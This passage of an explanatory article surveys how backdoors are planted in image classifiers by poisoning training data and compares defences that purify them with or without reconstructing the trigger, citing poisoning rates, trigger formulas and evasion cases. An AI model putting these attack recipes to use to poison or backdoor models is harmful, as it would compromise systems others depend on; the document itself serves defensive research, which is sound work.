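# Removing backdoors from neural networks without searching for the trigger

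## What a backdoor is and what a defender can do after training

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a neural network learns alongside its proper task. It makes the network give an answer chosen by an attacker when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on other inputs, which makes the backdoor hard to notice. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave one of the first demonstrations in *BadNets*. Their traffic-sign detector read ordinary signs about as well as one trained without a backdoor, but it classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the image of a small sticker was added to them. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it.

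Purification means changing an already trained network so that the backdoor no longer works. Researchers disagree about how to do it, mainly about whether the defender must first search for the trigger.

### How the backdoor gets in

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. Suppose an attacker can tamper with the training images. The attacker picks 5,000 at random (a poisoning rate of 10%), pastes a 3×3 checkerboard into the bottom left corner of each, and changes their labels to "aeroplane", the target class. The patch covers 9 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Someone else then trains a classifier on all 50,000 images as usual.

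Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its average error over all these images. About 4,500 of the 5,000 tampered images show something other than an aeroplane. A frog with the patch is labelled "aeroplane", while a frog without it is labelled "frog". Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) point out in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* that the network learns the patch because it has no other way to fit both labels.

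*Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost exactly this case. The poisoned network classified every triggered test image as the target class, while its accuracy on ordinary test images was 92.96%, compared with 95.21% for the unpoisoned network. A user who had only the poisoned network would have had little reason to suspect it, because its accuracy was close to normal. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large public benchmark of attacks and defences, lists 93.65% as the normal accuracy of a common network on CIFAR-10.

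A poisoning rate of 10% is conventional but high. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed only around 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 to make the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues test rates from 0.1% to 10%. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 defence papers in *SoK* and found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates.

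### The attacks

Later attacks mostly vary the trigger, the treatment of the labels, or how much of the training the attacker controls. These are the ones that recur in tests of purification:

- BadNets pastes a small fixed patch onto the image, as in the case above.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a whole second picture $k$ faintly into the image $x$, giving $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. The second picture can be a cartoon or plain random noise, and Karim and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2.
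- SIG, from Barni and colleagues, overlays faint stripes by adding $\Delta \sin(2\pi j f/m)$ to pixel column $j$ of an image $m$ columns wide, where $\Delta$ sets the strength and $f$ the number of stripes.
- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran's *WaNet* (2021), pastes nothing. It bends the image by a small, smooth warp that people hardly notice.
- Input-Aware, which some papers call the dynamic attack, uses a generator that makes a different trigger for each image.
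- LIRA learns a nearly invisible trigger and the network's weights together, in a single optimisation.
- Feature-space attacks replace the pixel pattern with a change of style or content. One runs the image through a style generator; another, the composite attack, combines features of two ordinary images.
- Clean-label attacks leave every label correct and put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class.

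SIG is a clean-label attack, and so is the label-consistent attack, which places its trigger on images that are hard to classify. *UltraClean* (2023) explains that a network relies more on the trigger when it cannot easily recognise the object in the image. Inspecting the training set would not reveal mislabelled images, such as a frog labelled "aeroplane", but the attacker has to alter more images. In Barni and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, success fell quickly once they altered less than 20% of the target class, whereas attacks that change labels can succeed with 1–4% of the samples. Karim and colleagues altered 80% of the target class for both of their clean-label attacks, which on CIFAR-10 is 4,000 images, or 8% of the training set.

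BadNets, Blended and SIG require the attacker to have access only to the training data. Wu and colleagues classify WaNet, Input-Aware and LIRA separately because the attacker also controls the training and can fit the trigger and the weights to each other. A defender who receives a trained network cannot tell from the outside whether the attacker controlled the training or only had access to the data.

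The attacker also chooses how the model should classify triggered inputs. In an all-to-one attack, they are all assigned to a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the true class. Gu and colleagues made the model label each triggered digit as the next one up, so a 3 was classified as a 4. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are numbered 0 to 9, class 9 wraps round to class 0. An all-to-all attack therefore has no single target class, which matters for any defence that relies on finding one.

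### What the defender holds

Gu and colleagues describe how a user can end up with a backdoored network by having an outside company train it, or by downloading a trained network and adapting it. The natural check is to measure accuracy on held-out images, but this misses the backdoor because none of those images contains the trigger. On handwritten digits, their backdoored networks had error rates at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's, and sometimes lower.

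Retraining a network for a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary images and 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger. The same procedure on a network without a backdoor gave 72.7% and 70.2%.

Purification works on a network after training, as do nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed. Someone with the training data can instead filter it or train more cautiously, and someone running the network can try to reject suspicious queries. A defender using purification can read and change every weight but does not have the poisoned data, does not know the trigger or the target class, and usually does not know whether there is a backdoor. Karim and colleagues therefore apply the same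 procedure to poisoned and unpoisoned networks.

What the defender does have is a clean set, meaning a small collection of trusted, correctly labelled examples. Papers usually give its size as a percentage of the training set, which hides how small it can be. On CIFAR-10:

| Clean set | Images | Images per class |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 250 |
| 1% | 500 | 50 |
| One-shot | 10 | 1 |

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) calls 5% the standard budget for clean data. Percentages are hard to compare between datasets. One per cent of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images is about 12,800 images, while one-shot purification on ImageNet uses 1,000, one for each class. The size of the clean set can also differ within a single comparison. Karim and colleagues gave their own method 1% of CIFAR-10 but gave two of its rivals 5%, so readers need to check the size of the clean set before comparing results.

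Defenders may not have such a set in practice. Experiments normally take it from the original training collection. Karim and colleagues, for example, set aside 500 CIFAR-10 images and trained on the other 49,500. Abad and colleagues call access to clean training data unrealistic for people who download a network from a public repository, and suggest that defences should manage with images of the same general kind that were never part of the training collection. That seems a fair demand, and a 1% clean set taken from CIFAR-10 itself is probably more useful to a defender than anything a downloader could assemble.

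### How to tell whether purification worked

Three numbers describe the result.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Barni and colleagues leave images of the target class out of this count, sensibly, since an aeroplane with a patch that comes out as "aeroplane" is no evidence of a backdoor. The label correction rate is the share of triggered images that the network returns to their true class. (Wu and colleagues call this last one robust accuracy.)

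A defender wants a low ASR and a high correction rate, but a low ASR does not guarantee a high correction rate. Suppose a backdoored model classifies 100 triggered images as "aeroplane", and none of them shows an aeroplane. The ASR is 100% and the correction rate is 0%. After one purification method, the model classifies 2 images as "aeroplane", 90 correctly and 8 as other wrong classes. After another, it classifies 2 as "aeroplane", 40 correctly and 58 as other wrong classes. Both methods reduce the ASR to 2%. With the second, the attacker can no longer reliably choose the model's answer, but the model still misclassifies 60 of the 100 images. The only general constraint is that the two rates cannot add up to more than 100%, because the model cannot assign an image to both the target class and its true class.

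Such gaps occur in practice. In Karim and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, I-BAU, a method that searches for harmful changes to the input and trains the network to resist them, reduced the SIG attack's ASR to 0.37%. Its correction rate was 39.46%, so roughly 60% of the triggered images were assigned to some third class. The best of the five methods compared, a fine-tuning method called FT-SAM, corrected only 57.64%. Karim and colleagues' own method corrected 55.18%, although it had the lowest ASR, 0.12%. Against the BadNets patch, these last two methods each corrected more than 85%.

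Part of the shortfall on SIG may come from the stripes themselves rather than the backdoor. They cover the whole picture, so even a network that had never been poisoned might misread many striped photographs. That network's accuracy on striped photographs would be the fair ceiling for the correction rate.

The number of classes seems to matter as well. Wu and colleagues measured how far the sum of the two rates falls short of 100%. The gap was smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes), CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They explain that the right class is harder to land on when there are more classes. The difficulty of the larger datasets can't fully explain the result, because normal accuracy is higher on GTSRB (98.11%) than on CIFAR-10, yet the gap is wider.

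A low ASR needs two more checks. One is clean accuracy, because a network that labels every input "frog" is useless but has an ASR of zero if the attacker's target is another class. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences report ASR, but only about 48% report clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures are about 80% and 39%.

The other check concerns the lowest ASR to expect, which is not zero because any classifier mistakes some images of one class for another, such as frogs for aeroplanes. Xu and colleagues measured the ASR of clean twins, which are networks trained with the same recipe and seed as the backdoored ones but without the poison (in practice, with at most ten poisoned images). On CIFAR-10, after they excluded twins with an ASR of 5% or above, the rest scored between 0.6% and 4.5%. If two purification methods leave ASRs of 1% and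 4%, the difference may therefore be only ordinary confusion between classes.

### The missing trigger

If the defender knew the trigger, purification would be simple, at least on paper. Take the clean set, stamp the checkerboard on every image, keep the true labels, and continue training. Karim and colleagues write this down as the ideal purification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{ideal}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i,\, f_\theta(x_i + \delta)\big)$$

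Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the images in the clean set, $y_i$ is the true label of $x_i$, $\delta$ is the trigger, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures how far the network's answer is from the label. The attacker trained on the poisoned images with the same expression, but with the target class in place of $y_i$. Training with the true label instead is close to ordinary data augmentation, in which a network trains on slightly altered copies of images so that it learns to ignore the alterations. It also directly optimizes for the correction rate, since the loss is low only when the network classifies a triggered frog as "frog".

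The formula fits some attacks better than others. BadNets uses a single fixed patch as $\delta$, while Input-Aware uses a different $\delta$ for each image. WaNet warps the image rather than adding a pattern to it, so its $\delta$ is simply the difference between the warped image and the original. For Input-Aware and WaNet, knowing the trigger means knowing the procedure that produces it.

In the laboratory, researchers can fine-tune a model on real triggered inputs with their correct labels. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) call this exact purification and use it as a reference point in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. A real defender can't do this because they have every term in the formula except the trigger, $\delta$.

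A defender who does not have the trigger can search for a substitute. The most literal version reconstructs the trigger by looking for a pattern that makes the network assign many kinds of images to one class. Other methods look for something that plays the same role. I-BAU searches for changes to the input, and ANP, a pruning method, searches for small changes to neurons that expose the ones responsible for the backdoor. Papers classify these methods differently. Min and colleagues reserve the label "trigger-inversion" for methods that reconstruct triggered images, and group I-BAU and ANP with the defences that use only clean data. Karim and colleagues count both among the methods that depend on a computationally intensive adversarial search. The broader grouping is more useful for questions of running time and reliability, because the long running time and possible errors come from the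 search, whatever it looks for. "Trigger search" here refers to all of these methods.

In search-free purification, the defender fine-tunes the network on the clean set, prunes neurons, or weakens some neurons with a mask (a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a neuron's weights). These methods don't use $\delta$, so the defender never looks for a trigger or a stand-in for one.

No image in the clean set contains the trigger, so a network can classify all of them correctly and still keep the backdoor, and the ordinary training loss does not penalise this. People who favour a search conclude that a defender must approximate the missing trigger. Those who skip the search are betting that the backdoor shares enough of the network with the proper task, or sits in distinctive enough neurons, that the right method can disable it using only clean images.

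## The case for searching for the trigger

People who favour a search see a backdoor as one specific wrong association. They argue that the surest way to remove it is to find the trigger, or something that sets off the same behaviour, and train the network to answer correctly despite it. Karim and colleagues want to avoid the search, but they partly concede the point by justifying their method as an approximation to training on the real trigger.

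An early test supports the argument. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, took six backdoored classifiers and fine-tuned each for a single pass, usually over a tenth of its training data. They tried this with clean images only, with the trigger that their search had recovered added to a fifth of the images, and with the real trigger added to a fifth. The labels were correct throughout. These are the ASRs:

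| Network | Before | Clean images only | Recovered trigger | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 93.37% | 0.57% | 0.29% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 95.69% | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| Faces (YouTube) | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% | 0.00% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% | 1.41% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% | 0.00% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

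The top four networks carry a BadNets patch. Clean images barely weakened the backdoor in any of them, while the recovered trigger removed it nearly as well as the real one. The bottom two networks were backdoored with the Trojan attack, in which the trigger is designed to excite particular neurons, and clean images removed most or all of the backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest that resetting a few key neurons is enough to disable a Trojan backdoor, whereas a BadNets backdoor is spread over all the layers.

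The test is also a little unfair to clean fine-tuning, which got only one pass. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned for 2,000 steps on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images at a fairly high learning rate and reduced the ASR of BadNets to 2.95%, but clean accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points. Since fine-tuning can work, the case for searching rests mainly on identifying what to change, so that the defender can leave the rest of the network as it is.

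### Neural Cleanse: one search per class

Making an unpoisoned network classify every photograph as an aeroplane takes a large change to each picture. With a backdoor, a small change can be enough. If adding a 3×3 checkerboard makes the network classify every photograph as an aeroplane, the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than the checkerboard. Neural Cleanse estimates this smallest change for each class and checks whether one of them is abnormally small.

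It assumes that the attacker pastes a pattern onto the image:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ holds the colours of the pattern and $m$ is a stencil with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where $m$ is 1 the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0 the image shows through. (Wang and colleagues call $m$ a mask, but it has nothing to do with the masks that turn neurons down.) For a candidate target class $t$, the search solves

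$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where the sum runs over clean images. The first term is low when the network assigns all of them to $t$. The second adds up the entries of the stencil and so penalises large patterns. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ as the search runs, so that the pattern shrinks while still flipping more than 99% of the images.

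The defender repeats this for every class. Each search normally returns some pattern, since a large enough one can push almost any network towards almost any class, so the defender compares their sizes. Suppose the stencils for ten classes have sizes 12, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 87.5, and the median distance from it is 12.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 18.5. The smallest stencil is 75.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 75.5/18.5, or about 4.1. Every other class has an index below 1.3. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its stencil is unusually small and its index is above 2. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2.

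To repair the network, the defender adds the recovered trigger to some of the clean images, keeps their true labels and fine-tunes. Wang and colleagues call this unlearning.

The recovered trigger does not have to look like the real one for unlearning to work. In the BadNets networks, it appeared in the right place but with pixels missing or discoloured. In the Trojan networks, it appeared elsewhere in the picture and was six to eleven times smaller. Unlearning still worked, apparently because the recovered and real triggers activate many of the same neurons near the end of the network.

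Testing a repair with a recovered trigger can also mislead. Wang and colleagues tried a different repair on Trojan Square, pruning the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. After they had pruned 30% of one layer, the recovered trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time, but the real one still succeeded 87.3% of the time. A defender without the real trigger could have measured only the lower figure and would have thought the backdoor was nearly removed.

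### I-BAU: searching during the repair

Neural Cleanse finishes each search before it repairs the network. But the network's weak points move as its weights change. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combine search and repair in a single problem, which their algorithm I-BAU solves approximately:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\, f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

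This is called a min-max problem. The inner part looks for the most damaging universal perturbation, a single change $\delta$ of size at most $C$ that is added to every clean image. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm.

The formula replaces the real trigger in the ideal purification loss with the worst possible $\delta$. If the real trigger is no larger than $C$, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss on the real trigger, so reducing the worst-case loss limits the damage the real trigger can do on the clean set. This seems to be the best theoretical argument for searching, because the defender only has to cover a region that contains the trigger, not identify it. However, the guarantee requires the true maximum, and a gradient search may stop well short of it.

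Zeng and colleagues maximise the error on the correct label because the defender does not know the target class. As a result, I-BAU runs the same search however many classes there are and does not assume that only a few are targets. In an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, where every class is a target, Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR only from 85.02% to 82.88%, while I-BAU reduced it to 10.46%.

The obvious way to solve a min-max problem is to alternate: find a damaging $\delta$, take a training step against it, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times and got erratic results, with the ASR falling slowly and differing widely between runs. One problem is that simple alternation treats $\delta$ as fixed while the weights change. I-BAU takes the dependence into account. Write $H(\delta,\theta)$ for the loss above and $\delta(\theta)$ for the perturbation that the search finds when the weights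 are $\theta$. The gradient for the outer step is then

$$\nabla_\theta H + \left(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta H$$

The first term is the ordinary training gradient. The second accounts for how the perturbation changes when the weights change. At an exact maximum inside the size limit, $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero and the second term vanishes, so it matters because real searches are inexact. Computing $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$ directly is impractical for a large network, so I-BAU approximates it from second derivatives, using the implicit function theorem and a few rounds of an iterative solver. This is the source of the term "implicit hypergradient" in the paper's title.

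With 5,000 clean images, I-BAU reduced the success rates of seven single-target attacks on CIFAR-10 from nearly 100% to between 3% and 18%. Zeng and colleagues regard about 10% as chance level on a ten-class task, so most of these rates are about as low as one would expect by that standard.

### ANP and AWM: searching inside the network

ANP, Wu and Wang's method, perturbs the network's neurons instead of the images. A neuron involved in the backdoor is nearly inactive on clean images, but it can become active without the trigger if the defender scales up its incoming weights and its bias (the constant added to its input). Wu and Wang searched for the perturbation that most increased the error on clean images. Under the same limits, backdoored networks made more mistakes than an unpoisoned one and assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class.

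ANP uses this to learn a mask for each neuron:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the clean set, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the disturbances, at most $\epsilon$ in size. The first term protects clean accuracy. The second is high if some disturbance can still make the network fail, so the optimisation lowers the masks of the neurons responsible. Finally, ANP removes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold and restores the others to full strength. Wu and Wang used a threshold of 0.2 in their tests, but one value may not suit every network.

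ResNet-18, a common network for CIFAR-10, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to learn. With 500 clean images, ANP reduced the ASRs of six attacks to below 4%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.47 points on average. The search seems to have helped preserve accuracy. When Wu and Wang learned the masks without disturbing the neurons, they could still remove the backdoor by pruning more than 5% of the neurons, but these included useful ones and accuracy fell sharply.

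More searching did not always help. Against the Blended attack with a small limit, $\epsilon=0.1$, increasing the search from one step to ten cut the ASR from 65.19% to 0.90%. With $\epsilon=0.4$, the same increase raised the ASR from 0.46% to 31.34%. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a strong search with a generous limit makes too many neurons look suspicious. There is no real counterpart here to I-BAU's guarantee, because the worst disturbance of the neurons is only a clue to where the backdoor is.

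The clue can also fail when the clean set is tiny. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, gave ANP ten images and found that the disturbed network no longer favoured the target class. Their method, AWM, changes two things. It gives each individual weight its own mask and leaves the masks as fractions, so there is no pruning threshold to choose. It also moves the search back to the input:

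$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\ \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(x;\, m\odot\theta) + \beta\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1\le\tau}\mathcal{L}(x+\Delta;\, m\odot\theta) + \gamma\lVert m\rVert_1$$

As in I-BAU, one perturbation $\Delta$ applies to all the images, and $\tau$ limits its total size. The last term pushes the masks towards zero, so a weight is kept only if it improves the other terms enough to outweigh this penalty.

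Chai and Chen also tested an intermediate version that had the new, finer masks but still disturbed the weights. With ten clean images, moving the search from the weights to the input raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 6 to 14 points under five attacks. The ASR fell for two of the attacks and rose for three. So the input search seems to have helped mainly by sparing useful weights, while the finer masks seem to have been responsible for much of the backdoor's removal.

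Critics often treat all these methods as one. Karim and colleagues, for example, list AWM among those that perturb weights, which fits the intermediate version but not the final one. What the search varies and what the repair changes are separate choices:

| Method | What the search varies | What the repair changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A pattern and stencil for each class | All weights, or selected neurons |
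| I-BAU | One perturbation for all images | All weights |
| ANP | The neurons | Removes neurons |
| AWM, intermediate version | The individual weights | A mask on each weight |
| AWM, final version | One perturbation for all images | A mask on each weight |

### Where the time goes

Ordinary fine-tuning runs the network forwards and backwards once for each update. A min-max method first improves its perturbation, and each step of that inner search needs another forward and backward run. With $k$ inner steps, an update takes very roughly $k+1$ times as much compute. ANP normally takes only one inner step, and Wu and Wang found that ten steps made it about four times slower.

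Neural Cleanse has a different problem, which is that it runs a separate search for each class, so it needs 10 searches for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the whole scan took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per class. Wang and colleagues cut this time by three quarters by running every search briefly, then finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and another 100 chosen at random.

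Searching for the trigger does not always make a defense slow. I-BAU has an inner search and a gradient that takes a lot of compute, but it does not scan the classes, and it often needed just one outer update against single-target attacks. Zeng and colleagues found it faster than fine-pruning, which does no search.

### Triggers that are not small, fixed or additive

*UNICORN* (2023) points out that most methods for reconstructing triggers build on Neural Cleanse, which assumes that the trigger is a static pattern of pixels. Attackers can choose triggers that this approach misses. On 32×32-pixel images of traffic signs, Neural Cleanse's outlier test stopped working when the trigger was a white square larger than 14×14 pixels, because the mask reconstructed for the target class was then about as large as the masks for the untouched classes. WaNet, which warps the image, and Input-Aware, which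 changes the trigger from one input to the next, do not use a static pattern at all.

*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports how often each search found the right target class on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse found it in every trial against BadNets and Blended, but in only 16% of trials against WaNet and 18% against Input-Aware, compared with 10% for guessing.

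Their own method, BTI-DBF, starts from clean images, because the defender has those but no examples of the backdoor. It first identifies the internal features that the network needs to classify the clean images correctly. It then trains a generator, a second network that alters images, to preserve those features and change the remaining ones as much as possible within a size limit. Finally, it fine-tunes the backdoored network on the altered images with their true labels. The method doesn't need to scan every class or assume a formula for how the attacker applies the trigger. BTI-DBF found the target class in at least 98% of trials for all six attacks. When used to repair networks, it reduced the success rate of every attack tested on three datasets to below 10%, while lowering accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

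Later papers found weaknesses in BTI-DBF. *BAN* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors with adversarial noise in the neurons, shows that BTI-DBF's first step can label every feature as benign, which leaves the generator no backdoor features to work from. *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF reproduced the BadNets patch well, but that its pattern for Blended was far from the real one and led to poor purification of the triggered images. The perfect detection score on Blended may still be correct, since a search can find the right class with the wrong pattern, but the wrong pattern matters for the repair, which trains on it.

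*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the min-max structure but drops the assumption that one perturbation fits all images. Its method, SAU, searches for a separate perturbation for each image, which suits triggers that vary between images. But a small change to a given image can make almost any network misclassify it, and most such changes have nothing to do with a backdoor. Training against all of them wastes effort and reduces accuracy.

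SAU narrows the search by keeping a copy of the original backdoored network. If the original assigns a triggered image to the target class and the trigger still works after the repair, the repaired network must give the same wrong answer. SAU therefore looks for image changes that make both networks predict the same wrong class, then trains the repaired network to stop matching the original's prediction on those images. Wei and colleagues prove that the worst-case error from these shared changes is a tighter upper limit on the backdoor's success than the ordinary worst-case error. The proof applies before some approximations that the working algorithm needs. On CIFAR-10, SAU reduced the ASR of the Input-Aware attack to 1.27%, compared with 63.36% for I-BAU.

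The proof still requires the trigger to lie inside the searched region, and the search can fail when it doesn't. SAU, which limited the change to any pixel value to 0.2, removed WaNet on CIFAR-10, where the attack's largest change averaged 0.172, but failed on Tiny ImageNet, where it averaged 0.348. ANP, which has no pixel limit, reduced the attack's success rate on Tiny ImageNet to 0.07%, but accuracy fell from 56.78% to 36.16%.

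I-BAU assumes a fixed trigger, but it can fail even when the trigger is fixed. In Wei and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, it left the plain BadNets patch, which is fixed, with an ASR of 98.31%, and Xu, Huang and colleagues got almost the same figure on 100 classes of ImageNet. Either the size limit excluded the patch or the search did not find it. The second possibility is more worrying for a defender because changing the limit would not fix it.

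### A verdict as well as a repair

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning and pruning, reconstructing a trigger lets the defender judge whether a network has a backdoor and identifies a candidate target class. *UNICORN* treats a network as backdoored if the search finds a pattern that controls the network's predictions. The defender can then reject a backdoored network instead of repairing it, or leave a clean one unchanged and lose no accuracy.

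The recovered trigger can also protect a network that is already in use. Wang and colleagues used it to build a filter that rejects inputs that activate the same neurons as the trigger. When set to reject 5% of ordinary images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in the BadNets networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan networks.

Not every search shows whether a network has a backdoor. I-BAU, SAU and AWM look for errors of any kind, and perturbed inputs cause those in an unpoisoned network too. ANP comes closer to detecting a backdoor, because a backdoored network's errors concentrate in the target class when its neurons are perturbed, but Wu and Wang use this only to choose which neurons to prune.

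Neural Cleanse's detection is less reliable than its repair. On the YouTube faces dataset, it correctly flagged the target class but also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. Training against the triggers it found for those classes as well lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. When nine separate triggers all targeted the same traffic sign class, a single run found only one of them, but three rounds of search and repair brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%. An attacker can also make the trigger work only on images from one class. The search then has to consider every pair of source and target classes, which for CIFAR-10 means 90 pairs instead of 10 classes.

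The outlier test has the most trouble when many classes are targets, because a small recovered trigger is then no longer unusual. On traffic signs, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers, but the individual searches still recovered the right patterns. With all 43 classes infected, Wang and colleagues ignored the test's result, trained the network against every recovered trigger, and reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

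## The case for fine-tuning on clean data alone

The simplest way to repair a network without searching for the trigger is to keep training it on clean data. The backdoor depends on particular weights, so training that moves those weights far enough should break it, whatever the trigger looks like. Plain fine-tuning often moves them too little. Several methods change the loss or the way the weights update in order to move these weights further.

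### Why plain fine-tuning stalls

A backdoored network already classifies most clean images correctly, so it has little left to learn from them. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the score of an image's correct class has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to that class. This size falls from 0.5 at $p=0.5$ to 0.001 at $p=0.999$.

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor for 100 passes over 5% of the training data. The attack success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. They compared the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning and found that the weight norms, which measure the overall size of each neuron's weights, had hardly changed. The gradients were small and about the same for every neuron,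 so the training did not single out the ones that carried the backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues identified those neurons by measuring how much each neuron's activation changed when they added the real trigger to an image. In all ten attacks they examined, the neurons that changed most tended to have the largest weight norms. This correlation gives a defender without the trigger a clue about which weights to change, but it does not show that large weights cause the backdoor.

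Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, followed the network along a straight line through weight space:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{\text{init}} + t\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2$$

Here $t=0$ gives the backdoored network, $t=1$ gives the fine-tuned one, and $t=2$ is twice as far from the backdoored network in the same direction. The fine-tuning used all the available clean images, so a shortage of data cannot explain the results. Between 0 and 1 the loss on clean images fell, but of the four backdoors only BadNets stopped working. WaNet, Input-Aware and SSBA (which hides a different faint pattern in each image) mostly survived. A little beyond $t=1$ the ASR dropped steeply while the clean loss hardly worsened, so fine-tuning had moved the network in a useful direction but not far enough.

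Their theoretical explanation is that the backdoored weights sit at a minimum of the loss on triggered images with the attacker's labels, so this loss should grow roughly in proportion to $t^2$ as the weights move away from it. This makes the result plausible but does not guarantee it, because the loss around a minimum can be flat in some directions.

Researchers disagree about how often plain fine-tuning fails. Zhu and colleagues used it to reduce the attack success rate of BadNets to 1.70%, but the rate for LF, a smooth low-frequency pattern, stayed at 93.89%. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* that fine-tuning the whole network on 1% of the data reduced the rate for Blended from 100% to 4.77%. Clean accuracy fell by 6.5 points in Karim and colleagues' test and by about 1 point in Zhu and colleagues', so Karim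 and colleagues' training probably moved the weights much further, which may explain the different results. Plain fine-tuning seems to fail mainly when it changes the weights little enough to preserve accuracy.

A lower poisoning rate also makes the repair harder. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) found that plain fine-tuning worked at rates of 10% and above but mostly failed at 5% and below. In a network poisoned at 10% with the Blended attack, the features of triggered images (the numbers that the last layer turns into class scores) were clearly separate from those of real target-class images. At 1% the two groups overlapped, so adjusting the last layer alone could not easily separate them.

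If overlapping features are the problem, forcing the features to change should help. Min and colleagues tried this by resetting the last layer to random weights. In one version they then trained the whole network, and in the other they froze the random last layer and trained everything before it. These are the ASRs at a poisoning rate of 1%:

| Attack | Before | Last layer only | Whole network | Whole network after reset | Everything before a frozen, reset last layer |
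|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.83% | 16.72% | 3.18% |
| Blended | 98.12% | 98.98% | 82.36% | 61.23% | 8.50% |
| SSBA | 79.54% | 82.39% | 30.16% | 21.04% | 5.58% |
| Label-consistent | 99.16% | 99.98% | 94.83% | 89.86% | 64.97% |

When the last layer is random and frozen, the rest of the network has to learn new features to classify the clean images. Fine-tuning this way weakened every backdoor tested, although the label-consistent attack still succeeded on most images.

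### NAD: learning from a fine-tuned copy

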